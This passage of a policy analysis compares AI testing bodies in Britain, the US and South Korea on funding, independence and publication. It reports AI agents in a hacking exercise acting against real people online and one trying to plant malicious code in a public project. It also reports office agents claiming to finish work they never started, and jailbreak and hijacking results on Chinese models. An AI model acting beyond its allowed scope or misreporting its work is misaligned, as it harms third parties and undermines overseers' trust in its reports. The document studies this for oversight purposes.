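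### An accident and its disclosure

Two months before the dispute, AISI had an accident of its own. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. Over the previous few days, AI agents in a hacking exercise had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being alert.

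AISI ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. It also cut off its staff's access to the most capable models. It notified GitHub, the website that hosted the software project, and contacted other people the agents had affected. According to Cyber Daily, the public account appeared on 4 August, a week after the discovery. A 35-page technical report accompanied it.

AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October it described its security changes and the remaining work, and it was able to resume most of its evaluations. Staff now have to justify giving agents internet access, which they had previously allowed by default in these exercises. AISI also promised monitoring that could block an agent's actions during a test, and asked METR for an outside review. A further study, on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did, followed on 23 October.

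The accident may also have reduced AISI's freedom to decide how it tests. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI promised to review how outside testers use its models, including their requests for internet access and the conditions for stopping a test. These precautions are sensible, but they also give a developer more say over how its models are tested, and AISI has no legal power to insist on different terms.

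AISI's admission should lower trust in its ability to contain dangerous models. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier, weaker models and was too slow to revisit that decision. It discovered the problem through general security monitoring because it had no system for monitoring the exercise in real time. The later changes should restore some trust, though outsiders will need more than AISI's assurance that they work.

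The admission should raise trust in AISI's honesty, but only somewhat, because even a less honest body might have owned up. Silence would have been risky after a reviewer had publicly challenged the agent's code, and while OpenAI and Anthropic were disclosing accidents of their own that summer. Stronger evidence of honesty is that AISI also revealed a mistake outsiders were unlikely to discover. It had set up some of the tasks wrongly, so the agents treated going beyond the intended limits as the only way to succeed.

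AISI also described these events too favourably. It wrote that the agents' behaviour was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", and that it had found it in "a controlled evaluation". But the agents contacted strangers for days before anyone noticed, so the evaluation was not well controlled.

The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators asked whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' new tools. That seems unlikely in AISI's case, since it had nothing to sell and had to suspend part of its work. But the commentators' suspicion suggests that disclosure does little to win over people who already distrust the industry.

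The parliamentary committee believes that the incidents damaged public trust in AI. American polls provide little evidence of this, since the share of people who thought AI was advancing too fast barely changed between February and September. British opinion may have changed more, and neither poll covered testing bodies.

### Public money for British AI

While DSIT was responsible for AISI, it was also investing in AI. According to its annual report for 2025 to 2026, DSIT set up the Sovereign AI Unit in November 2025, with up to £500 million, the same year it launched the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. In October 2026 the Treasury added £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests directly in British AI companies. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain should not rely entirely on technology built overseas.

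| Programme | Public money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million (2025) | Support for British AI |
| Sovereign AI Fund | £60 million extra (2026) | Investment in British AI companies |
| AISI | £120 million extra (2026) | Testing, research and technical standards |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million (2026) | Detecting biological threats with AI |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million (2026) | AI tools for cyber defence |

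The October package gave AISI twice as much new money as the Sovereign AI Fund, so ministers were not underfunding AISI to pay for the investments. The Treasury also used the trust argument, saying that spending on security would give investors confidence to build in Britain and help drive adoption.

More awkwardly, the British government now depends on two foreign developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, both for access to the models it tests and for much of the promised support for one of its flagship projects, the new biosecurity laboratory. The two companies have offered the laboratory up to £200 million in credits, meaning prepaid use of their models. That is twice the public money for the laboratory and more than the new money for AISI, though credits cost a company less to provide than their face value. Google DeepMind is another partner in the laboratory.

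The Sovereign AI Unit creates less of a direct conflict of interest. It backs British companies, while AISI focuses on frontier models, most of which come from American developers. AISI therefore rarely has to evaluate a company that the British state partly owns. This could change if a company backed by the fund began developing frontier models.

### Plans for legislation

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful AI models. More than two years later, the parliamentary committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The committee had taken evidence on 13 October, two days after the access dispute ended. It heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then asked four developers how they worked with AISI (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new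 inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). AISI appeared on the last panel.

The committee's report of 18 November identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the missing powers over access and release and the lack of any general duty on developers to report incidents. The committee also raised the problem that, under voluntary cooperation, nothing guarantees any action when AISI and a developer disagree about whether a model is safe. This problem gets less attention than access, and even full access would not solve it.

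Burnham responded to some of these concerns on 30 November by calling for international agreement on four "guardrails": human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. He told MPs that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript that the committee's chair published (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency next year and hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

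AISI's directors supplied much of the evidence for Burnham's speech in a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They thought AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to control it, though they were quite uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports their view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods will work on more powerful systems. Burnham deserves credit for having the letter published at once, but it supported his case for international action, so it was a weaker test of AISI's independence than a letter criticising his own policy would have been.

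None of this yet gives AISI legal powers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Burnham promised to pass, covers data centres and essential services such as energy and health, and would require organisations within its scope to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital could therefore be legally required to report an AI-assisted attack, while the company that built the AI would still have no duty to show AISI its next model.

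### AISI as the anchor of an assurance industry

In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri proposed that AISI build up work that depends less on early access, which they think it can no longer take for granted. Their main suggestion is that AISI should anchor a British industry that checks AI systems for paying customers.

The plan starts with Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, which several other governments' testers already use. If Inspect became the standard tool, new assurance firms would have lower costs, and British firms could hire people who already knew it. AISI would also help set the requirements for what Cavanaugh and Camilleri call "sovereign assurance", in which domestic firms check the AI used in critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which assesses certifiers and laboratories, could certify firms that met the requirements, and the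 certificate would help them win private customers too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a market forecast of nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, about three times what DSIT forecast for 2035 in its 2024 study, so the future size of the market is very uncertain.

AISI could do much of this work without permission from Washington, because a British electricity company that wants an AI system it has bought checked can give examiners access itself. The work would also bring AISI closer to firms that have found a use for AI but hesitate over its risks. Better assurance seems most likely to increase adoption among these firms.

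Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen AISI's remit, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff. For instance, they advise it not to become a research funder, though it already runs a programme that has raised £27 million and supported 60 projects on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). The wider remit would also give AISI a commercial interest. If ministers judged it partly by the growth of the assurance industry, it would have a reason to write requirements that British firms could easily meet. Leaving certification to the UK Accreditation Service would reduce that danger, but AISI would still help decide what the certificate meant.

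The new customers would also want different tests. An employer buying recruitment software needs to know whether it treats applicants fairly, but ministers removed bias from AISI's remit in 2025.

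## The United States: from published reports to classified testing

AISI depends on American companies for most of the models it tests. The American testing body is in the same country as those companies, and by May 2026 it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. But it has far less money than AISI and spent much of 2026 without a permanent director. Since June 2026, the US government has also been building a classified testing process centered on the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency.

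### Three names

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. According to NIST, the institute drafted guidance on how developers should evaluate and reduce their models' risks, and ran joint pre-deployment tests with its British counterpart. The Congressional Research Service notes that the institute's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing. The government could therefore decide whether to publish, even when the institute was publishing most freely.

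Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety on returning to office in January 2025. That June, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a mandate that emphasized competition between countries. It was to serve as industry's main point of contact in the government, compare American systems with those of adversaries, and track the adoption of foreign AI. In its AI Action Plan, published a month later, the administration also told CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

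In September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026). CAISI then became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its official tasks changed little. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre still makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. It also still compares American and foreign systems and looks for hidden backdoors in the foreign ones.

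The centre's tasks also include representing American interests abroad, by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and helping to ensure American "dominance" of international standards. So the centre's mandate includes promoting the industry it tests. The mandate also limits its national security testing of commercial models to "unclassified evaluations", which leaves classified testing to other agencies.

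### Money and leadership

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November 2026. The report called the centre "tiny" and said it had lost staff. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A developer would probably rather have a voluntary tester than a regulator.

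Its leadership has changed repeatedly. In April 2026 the government appointed Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and removed him after four days. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in a letter to the commerce secretary that many people blamed the removal on the administration's hostility to Anthropic (Khanna (2026)). The suspicion is plausible, because earlier in the year the administration had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A government could also reasonably doubt that a tested company's former employee should run the tests, but Burns' career was publicly known when it appointed him.

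The next director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. International Business Times' *Another AI Leader In The Trump Admin Has Quit* (2026) reported that he had quit, but Khanna's letter calls the departure a resignation in one place and a White House dismissal in another, so the reason is unclear. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has since run the centre as well, and in November it still had no permanent head. An acting director who also runs a whole agency has little time for the centre, and probably little standing to resist White House pressure.

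### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The full text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measures how good AI models are at hacking.
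2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building is above the threshold.
4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

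Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, which comes before its public release. News reports often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release. The order does not set how long the partners' early access lasts, so the public could wait more than 30 days for a model, or less if the government finishes early. An earlier draft reportedly allowed the government 90 days.

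The NSA can run its benchmark on any model it can buy or download, even if the developer objects. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers could not opt out of the NSA's oversight, which is true only in this limited sense. The order gives the NSA no power to demand an unreleased model, and expressly rules out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence or permit.

Companies may still feel pressure to cooperate with the order's voluntary scheme. About ten days after Trump signed the order, the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers in response, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. A developer that knows the government can do this has a strong reason to cooperate. The Congressional Research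 Service suggests that Congress consider how the episode affects companies' compliance.

The order's tests cover only hacking, and the order does not name the US centre in any role. The Commerce Department takes part through NIST's director, who is only one of several officials the lead agencies must consult.

The NSA is well qualified to judge models' hacking ability, since it breaks into foreign networks and protects the American government's most sensitive ones. But it has its own uses for models that are good at hacking. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. An agency that wants to use a model may judge its dangers differently from one that only has to protect the public.

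The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. The order is less specific about who decides on individual models, since developers are to ask "the Federal Government" for a decision. But outsiders could not check the decision whoever made it, because the threshold is secret.

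The federation also criticises the lack of published criteria for trusted partners. The order mentions that organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get better defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It doesn't explain how the government and a developer should choose among them. A bank with early access can find and fix its weak points before attackers get the same model. Without published criteria, a bank left off the list can't tell whether it failed a security check or had worse connections.

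The Congressional Research Service notes that the order comes with no new money, so agencies have to pay for the work from existing budgets. The Treasury, for example, has to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs, but did not specifically request funds for this for the 2027 financial year.

### How publication stopped

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the US centre to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The officials included Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office later asked developers to withhold new models from AISI. The instruction came as officials grew more worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or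 biological weapons. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

Information about the centre had already begun to disappear from the Commerce Department's website. On 5 May the department announced there that Microsoft, Google and xAI would submit new models for security testing before release, but it then took the page down, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*.

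Members of both parties objected. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to ask that the centre's research be published "to the extent possible" (Budd (2026)). He argued that open results help other researchers and that the centre's reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and only copied in the commerce secretary, who was formally responsible for the centre. In a letter on 13 August, Khanna asked why the centre's reports had been blocked and why its directors had gone, and requested answers by 1 September.

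The centre kept publishing reports on Chinese models for a while after the reported instruction to stop, although its other reports ceased. In July it published an assessment of GLM-5.2 and a joint assessment with AISI of Kimi K3. Officials may have made exceptions for Chinese models, or for models that anyone can download, since developers of downloadable models have few secrets for the government to protect.

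By November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project had sued under the Freedom of Information Act for documents about the voluntary framework, and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director nonetheless declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. This refusal is harder to defend than secrecy about test results, because the public could learn who takes part in the framework and what its rules are without learning how to carry out a cyberattack.

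### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a story from The Information, adds that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited the two men about six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, the White House was already helping to run the centre when publication stopped. In November the Associated Press described the new arrangement as informal.

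Critics fear that the White House will alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes AI policy.

The supporters' argument has some merit. A warning about a dangerous model is of little use if it comes from a standards agency that the president's advisers ignore, and the centre's budget of $10 million a year suggests that it had few powerful backers while it was there. But the promised benefits had not appeared by November, when the centre still had the same small budget and no permanent director.

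No public evidence shows that the White House has changed a finding, but it has influenced who runs the centre and what the centre publishes. Outsiders would also struggle to detect a changed finding in a report they can't read. AISI has also moved closer to the head of government, but it continued to publish, and in September it released an unflattering result about OpenAI. Being close to political leaders seems more dangerous for a testing body when it doesn't publish its results.

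### The evaluations of Chinese models

Under its second name, the centre published at least five evaluations of Chinese models. They are a good case for examining the worry about capture, because they may have been either safety tests or advertisements for American companies.

The case for calling them advertisements is strongest for the evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. The centre compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports these results:

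- The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.
- With a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
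- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

In the announcement, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A safety tester has no obvious reason to compare prices. The price comparison also used only one American model, so it doesn't show that American models are cheaper in general. The propaganda test covered Chinese narratives, so it could not show whether American models had a slant of their own.

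The announcement also presented DeepSeek's weakness at hacking as a shortcoming, without distinguishing usefulness from safety. The weakness is a drawback for a security company choosing a tool, but a low hacking score is good news in a safety test because the model would be less useful to a criminal. By that measure the American models were more dangerous, although their safeguards were much better.

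Still, the results on hijacking and jailbreaking are real safety findings. A company whose AI agent reads customers' emails needs to know whether a stranger's email could make the agent send out passwords. The comparison was also fair to DeepSeek in one respect, because the centre used DeepSeek's most secure model for both results. The private firm Enkrypt AI had found similar weaknesses in DeepSeek's R1 earlier that year.

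Later evaluations were more even-handed. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* called the model the most capable from China at its release in November 2025, though behind the leading American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that the Chinese developer's model, released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its general ability was about equal to that of an OpenAI model from six months earlier, and its hacking ability matched that of an Anthropic model from four months earlier.

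| Test (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known software flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| Difficult "capture the flag" exercises | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| School competition mathematics | 97.8 | 95.0 | 95.7 | 98.7 |

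GLM-5.2 was about level with the American models in science and mathematics but well behind in hacking and programming. The programming test in the third row is private, so no developer could have trained a model on its questions. Z.ai had placed its model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but on the private test the centre found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. A government tester can usefully check a developer's claims with such a test, although readers have to trust a test they can't see.

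The safeguard results were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. But in ten tasks where the testers had it build attacks step by step as an agent, it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models but less often than other Chinese models. The centre warned that anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

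To test GLM-5.2 fairly, the centre used the settings that Z.ai recommends, including a prompt without which the mathematics scores would have been 5% to 10% lower. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's own results to check that it was running the model properly. For the tests of ability, the centre used versions of the American models that have some safeguards switched off and aren't available to the public. That is the right way to measure how dangerous a model could be, but a business comparing products might find the public versions less capable at hacking than the tested ones.

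AISI's involvement makes the Kimi K3 results harder to dismiss as American promotion. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the two bodies' tests of whether the model could attack computers by itself. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model completed it in one of ten attempts, after the testers had given it a way into the network. Nobody was defending the network, so a real attack would probably be harder.

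The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that on another test, the leading American models took full control of the target software in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 never did. This result matters as much to a British hospital as to an American one, because criminals anywhere can download Kimi K3.

Khanna complained that the centre had stopped reporting on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although it was supposed to evaluate both under the AI Action Plan. The GLM-5.2 assessment leaves them out without giving a reason, which makes it a more technical report. Officials may have had diplomatic motives, but the centre would probably not have dropped its most politically useful test if promotion had been the only purpose.

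The evaluations were therefore both safety tests and trade promotion. The measurements look sound, especially those from 2026, and the promotion is mainly in the choice of what to test and how to announce it. This bias can mislead readers even when every number is correct. Someone who reads five reports on the weaknesses of Chinese models, and none devoted to the weaknesses of American ones, could easily conclude that American models are safe, when the reports show only that American safeguards were better than Chinese ones.

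### The programme to build and export American AI

The same government is trying to make American AI the world's standard. The White House says in *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* that "America is in a race" for super intelligence and intends to win it. It argues that whoever builds the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits.

The Trump administration's main scientific programme is the Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025. Fifteen federal agencies work with companies, universities and the Department of Energy's national laboratories to apply AI to scientific problems. Britain, by contrast, invests in domestic AI companies. The United States already has the leading developers, and Genesis gives them a large public partner. Two orders from July 2025 help the industry more directly. One speeds up federal permits for data centres,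 and the other promotes exports of the whole American AI "stack", including chips, models and standards, to allied countries.

The export programme gives the government a stake in the centre's results. A foreign ministry deciding between American and Chinese models could find the centre's reports persuasive, particularly those the centre wrote with AISI. An American company could lose the sale if the centre published a finding that its leading model had poor safeguards. Honest reports would still help exports in the long run if buyers came to trust them, but officials trying to close a deal this year may not want to wait for that trust to develop.

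In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The task force will coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and the public. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads American AI policy as the president's "AI czar" and is charged with maintaining the country's lead. Trump has also asked a council of scientific advisers to report on AI's risks, so safety has a place in the new structure. But the people now coordinating AI policy state leadership in AI as their goal, and the centre's staff work increasingly close to them.

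### What outsiders can learn from secret tests

In the earlier example, 800 of 1,000 new models were safe, so a person who saw no test results thought each one 80% likely to be safe. Now suppose the government tests all the models in secret and privately persuades developers to repair half of the unsafe ones before release. Now 900 of the 1,000 released models, or 90%, are safe. The secret tests have made people safer, but the public can't distinguish this case from one in which the tests changed nothing. People who need 90% confidence before they use a model would still stay away, although they would have good reason to use it.

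Secret testing can therefore reduce harm without doing much for trust or adoption. It most directly benefits the trusted partners. For example, a water company with early access to a model can find and fix its own weak points without knowing how the model scored. The public also benefits if this prevents an outage, but it cannot know that a test helped.

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* argues that the secrecy undermines public trust in the United States and abroad. This may overstate the effect on Americans, who in Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey had more confidence in the military and intelligence agencies to develop AI than in the civilian government. But anyone reassured by the NSA's involvement would be relying on its reputation, without seeing any test results. Foreign buyers, whom the export programme needs to convince, have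 less reason to trust an American intelligence agency than Americans do.

The government has good reasons to keep parts of the process secret. A developer that knew the benchmark could train its model to score below the threshold, and an attacker could learn from a detailed account of a successful hack. These reasons apply to test questions and unrepaired flaws, but hardly to a list of the models tested or a summary of each one's results. The 21-page GLM-5.2 assessment reported scores for hacking ability and described weaknesses in the model's safeguards without giving instructions for an attack. A hospital that wants to buy an American model has no comparable report from the centre, because American models appear in that assessment only for comparison.

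## Countries that test AI models while funding their own

Several governments outside Britain and the United States now both test AI models and fund new ones. South Korea is the most informative case, because its testing body has examined the models the government is funding. In most other countries, the testing bodies do other work, such as writing guidance or studying foreign models.

### South Korea: testing the national contenders

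South Korea's science ministry launched a competition in June 2025 to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt for their own products. The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The ministry chose five teams, and after each round it drops the weaker ones and concentrates computing power on the rest. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage remain in the competition, and the ministry expects to name two finalists in February 2027.

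Foreign models improved faster than the planners had expected, so the Korean government plans to start a second programme, for frontier models, in March 2027 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The National Assembly approved the funding on 2 December. The final budget allocates 9.4 trillion won (about $7 billion) to AI, including 4.6 trillion for chips, data and researchers to build a top-tier Korean model (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*).

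South Korea's testing body, the AI Safety Institute, opened in November 2024 inside ETRI, a state electronics and telecommunications research institute under the same ministry. The AI Basic Act, South Korea's general AI law, gave the institute a firmer legal basis when it came into force in January 2026. The OECD describes the institute's role under the Act as protecting people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks. The Act does not let the institute demand a model or stop a release. The institute's website, *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI*, also gives it the commercial purpose of helping Korean AI companies "enhance their competitiveness and expand globally".

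The institute has run safety tests on the models in the national competition. Its director, Kim Myuhng-joo, listed these tests among its main achievements in an interview with 김 (2026), *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. So a state tester can operate alongside a state model programme and even test its models. But safety seems to have had little influence on who won the competition.

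The second round, in August 2026, shows how little. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, gives the scoring:

| Part of the score | Points | Average of the four teams | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| International benchmark of general ability | 25 | 9.48 | 11.9 (Motif) |
| Korean benchmark, including safety | 15 | 13.05 | 13.4 (SK Telecom) |
| Outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | 29.5 (LG) |
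| Heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 10.53 | 11.6 (SK Telecom) |
| Members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | 7.6 (LG) |

Safety appears by name only in the Korean benchmark, as one of seven subjects including mathematics and general knowledge. A different state agency ran that benchmark. If the seven subjects counted equally, safety was worth about two points in 100. The best team beat the average by only 0.35 points overall, so the benchmark can hardly have separated the teams. The published scoring has no item for the institute's own tests. Experts may have considered safety when they judged each team's strategy, but the official categories were technology, results and wider impact.

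Motif, the eliminated team, had the highest score for general ability. The ministry evidently wanted more than performance, and after complaints about the first round it had given more weight to originality and usefulness. It could have given more weight to safety too.

### What the Korean institute publishes

From January 2025 to April 2026 the institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models. In May 2026 it published their names and the subjects it had tested, but not the results. Kanana, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao, was the only one whose results had been made public in any detail by then. In December 2025 the science ministry announced that Kanana had scored higher on safety than Meta's Llama 3.1 and the French company Mistral's 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025).

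Meta and Mistral had released those two models in 2024, so the comparison was already out of date. Kakao was not one of the five teams in the national competition, so the only named result, which favored a Korean product, did not cover the models the state was funding. A reader who knew that 41 other results existed should have been as cautious about it as about results from a tester that publishes only its passes.

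People in the industry suspect that the institute stayed quiet partly because publication would expose the gap between foreign models and the national contenders, according to *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* (이, 2026). This is speculation from unnamed people, but the ministry gave a similar reason for limiting what it published about the competition itself, saying it did so partly because of the effects on the companies.

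The institute has since promised to be more open. In June 2026 it released a joint report with Singapore's testing body on whether AI agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office tasks. Agents that were good at the tasks often mishandled data, and some reported finishing work they had never started. The report identifies the models only as A, B and C, so buyers can learn what to watch for but not which products to avoid. Kim said the institute might still withhold some names but would publish as much as possible from now on unless the company refused, though companies with bad results are the most likely to do so.

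The ministry defended its record by telling Money Today, for *Can't verify safety before launch* (2026), that very few governments had published evaluations of commercial models, and that Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia had published none. It credited Britain with only two joint projects with the United States, but the two countries had published a third, on Kimi K3, the month before. The ministry's broader point is still fair, because most members of the international network of testing bodies have told the public almost nothing about particular products.

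### Access, staff and independence

None of the institute's 42 tests took place before the model's release, and Korea has no legal channel for pre-release testing, according to the same report. In November Kim said the institute had helped to check AI before Kakao and the National Assembly began using it. These checks were presumably on services built with finished models, which would fit the ministry's statement. Kim wants to use diplomacy and law to get earlier access, and complained that companies don't let the institute in just because it wants to test something. By June 2026 the institute or its ministry had signed cooperation agreements with Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but an agreement to share methods does not guarantee early access to a model.

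The institute is also small, with six people who test models and one in the same office who works on law and standards. 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, takes these figures from the office of Lee Jeong-heon, a member of parliament for the governing Democratic Party. The institute's 2026 budget is 8.9 billion won (about $6.6 million). It has five servers for running models, two of which it rents. Lee's office says this is not enough to test the largest models properly, or versions with the safeguards removed.

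The ministry plans to buy 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation AI chips for 3.85 trillion won, 서 (2026) reports in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. AI servers commonly hold eight chips each. If the institute's servers do too, it has about 40 older chips for testing the models that Korean developers build with the new ones. Testing a model takes far less computing power than training it, but tests of agents are long, and testers have to repeat them many times.

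The institute's position inside ETRI caused a more direct conflict. ETRI belonged to one of the five original teams, a consortium led by the games company NC's AI business, so the national safety tester's host was competing for public support with the companies whose models the tester would examine. The conflict ended when that team failed to reach the second round, and nothing suggests that it affected a test. It arose because an AI research institute is a convenient place to put testers but is also likely to compete for AI grants.

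Lee wants to amend the AI Basic Act so that the institute has its own budget and chooses its own staff. Another bill, from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. It was one of nine bills to amend the Act in about six weeks, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Some of the others would loosen rules, for example by exempting minor AI edits from labelling.

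In October, the government's AI strategy committee rejected calls from abroad for slower development and proposed building frontier models while improving checks even faster (박, 2026, *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*). But the draft budget would raise spending on models, computing and data by 116% to 6.149 trillion won, and spending on safety and trust by 36% to 27.4 billion won, a ratio of 224 to 1. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports these figures, which another Democratic member of parliament, Lee Joo-hee, obtained from the ministry. The ratio was 36 to 1 in 2024, and the growth rates imply that it was about 140 to 1 in 2026. The safety figure also includes work on deepfakes and ethics, so the ratio for testing alone must be even higher.

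After this criticism the ministry promised new safety measures in December, according to Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026). The measures are urgent partly because the state is about to offer free chatbots and agents built on Korean models, with room for ten million users a day. The 2027 budget proposal included 250 billion won for this service, 28 times the institute's current annual budget.

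### Japan: guidance first

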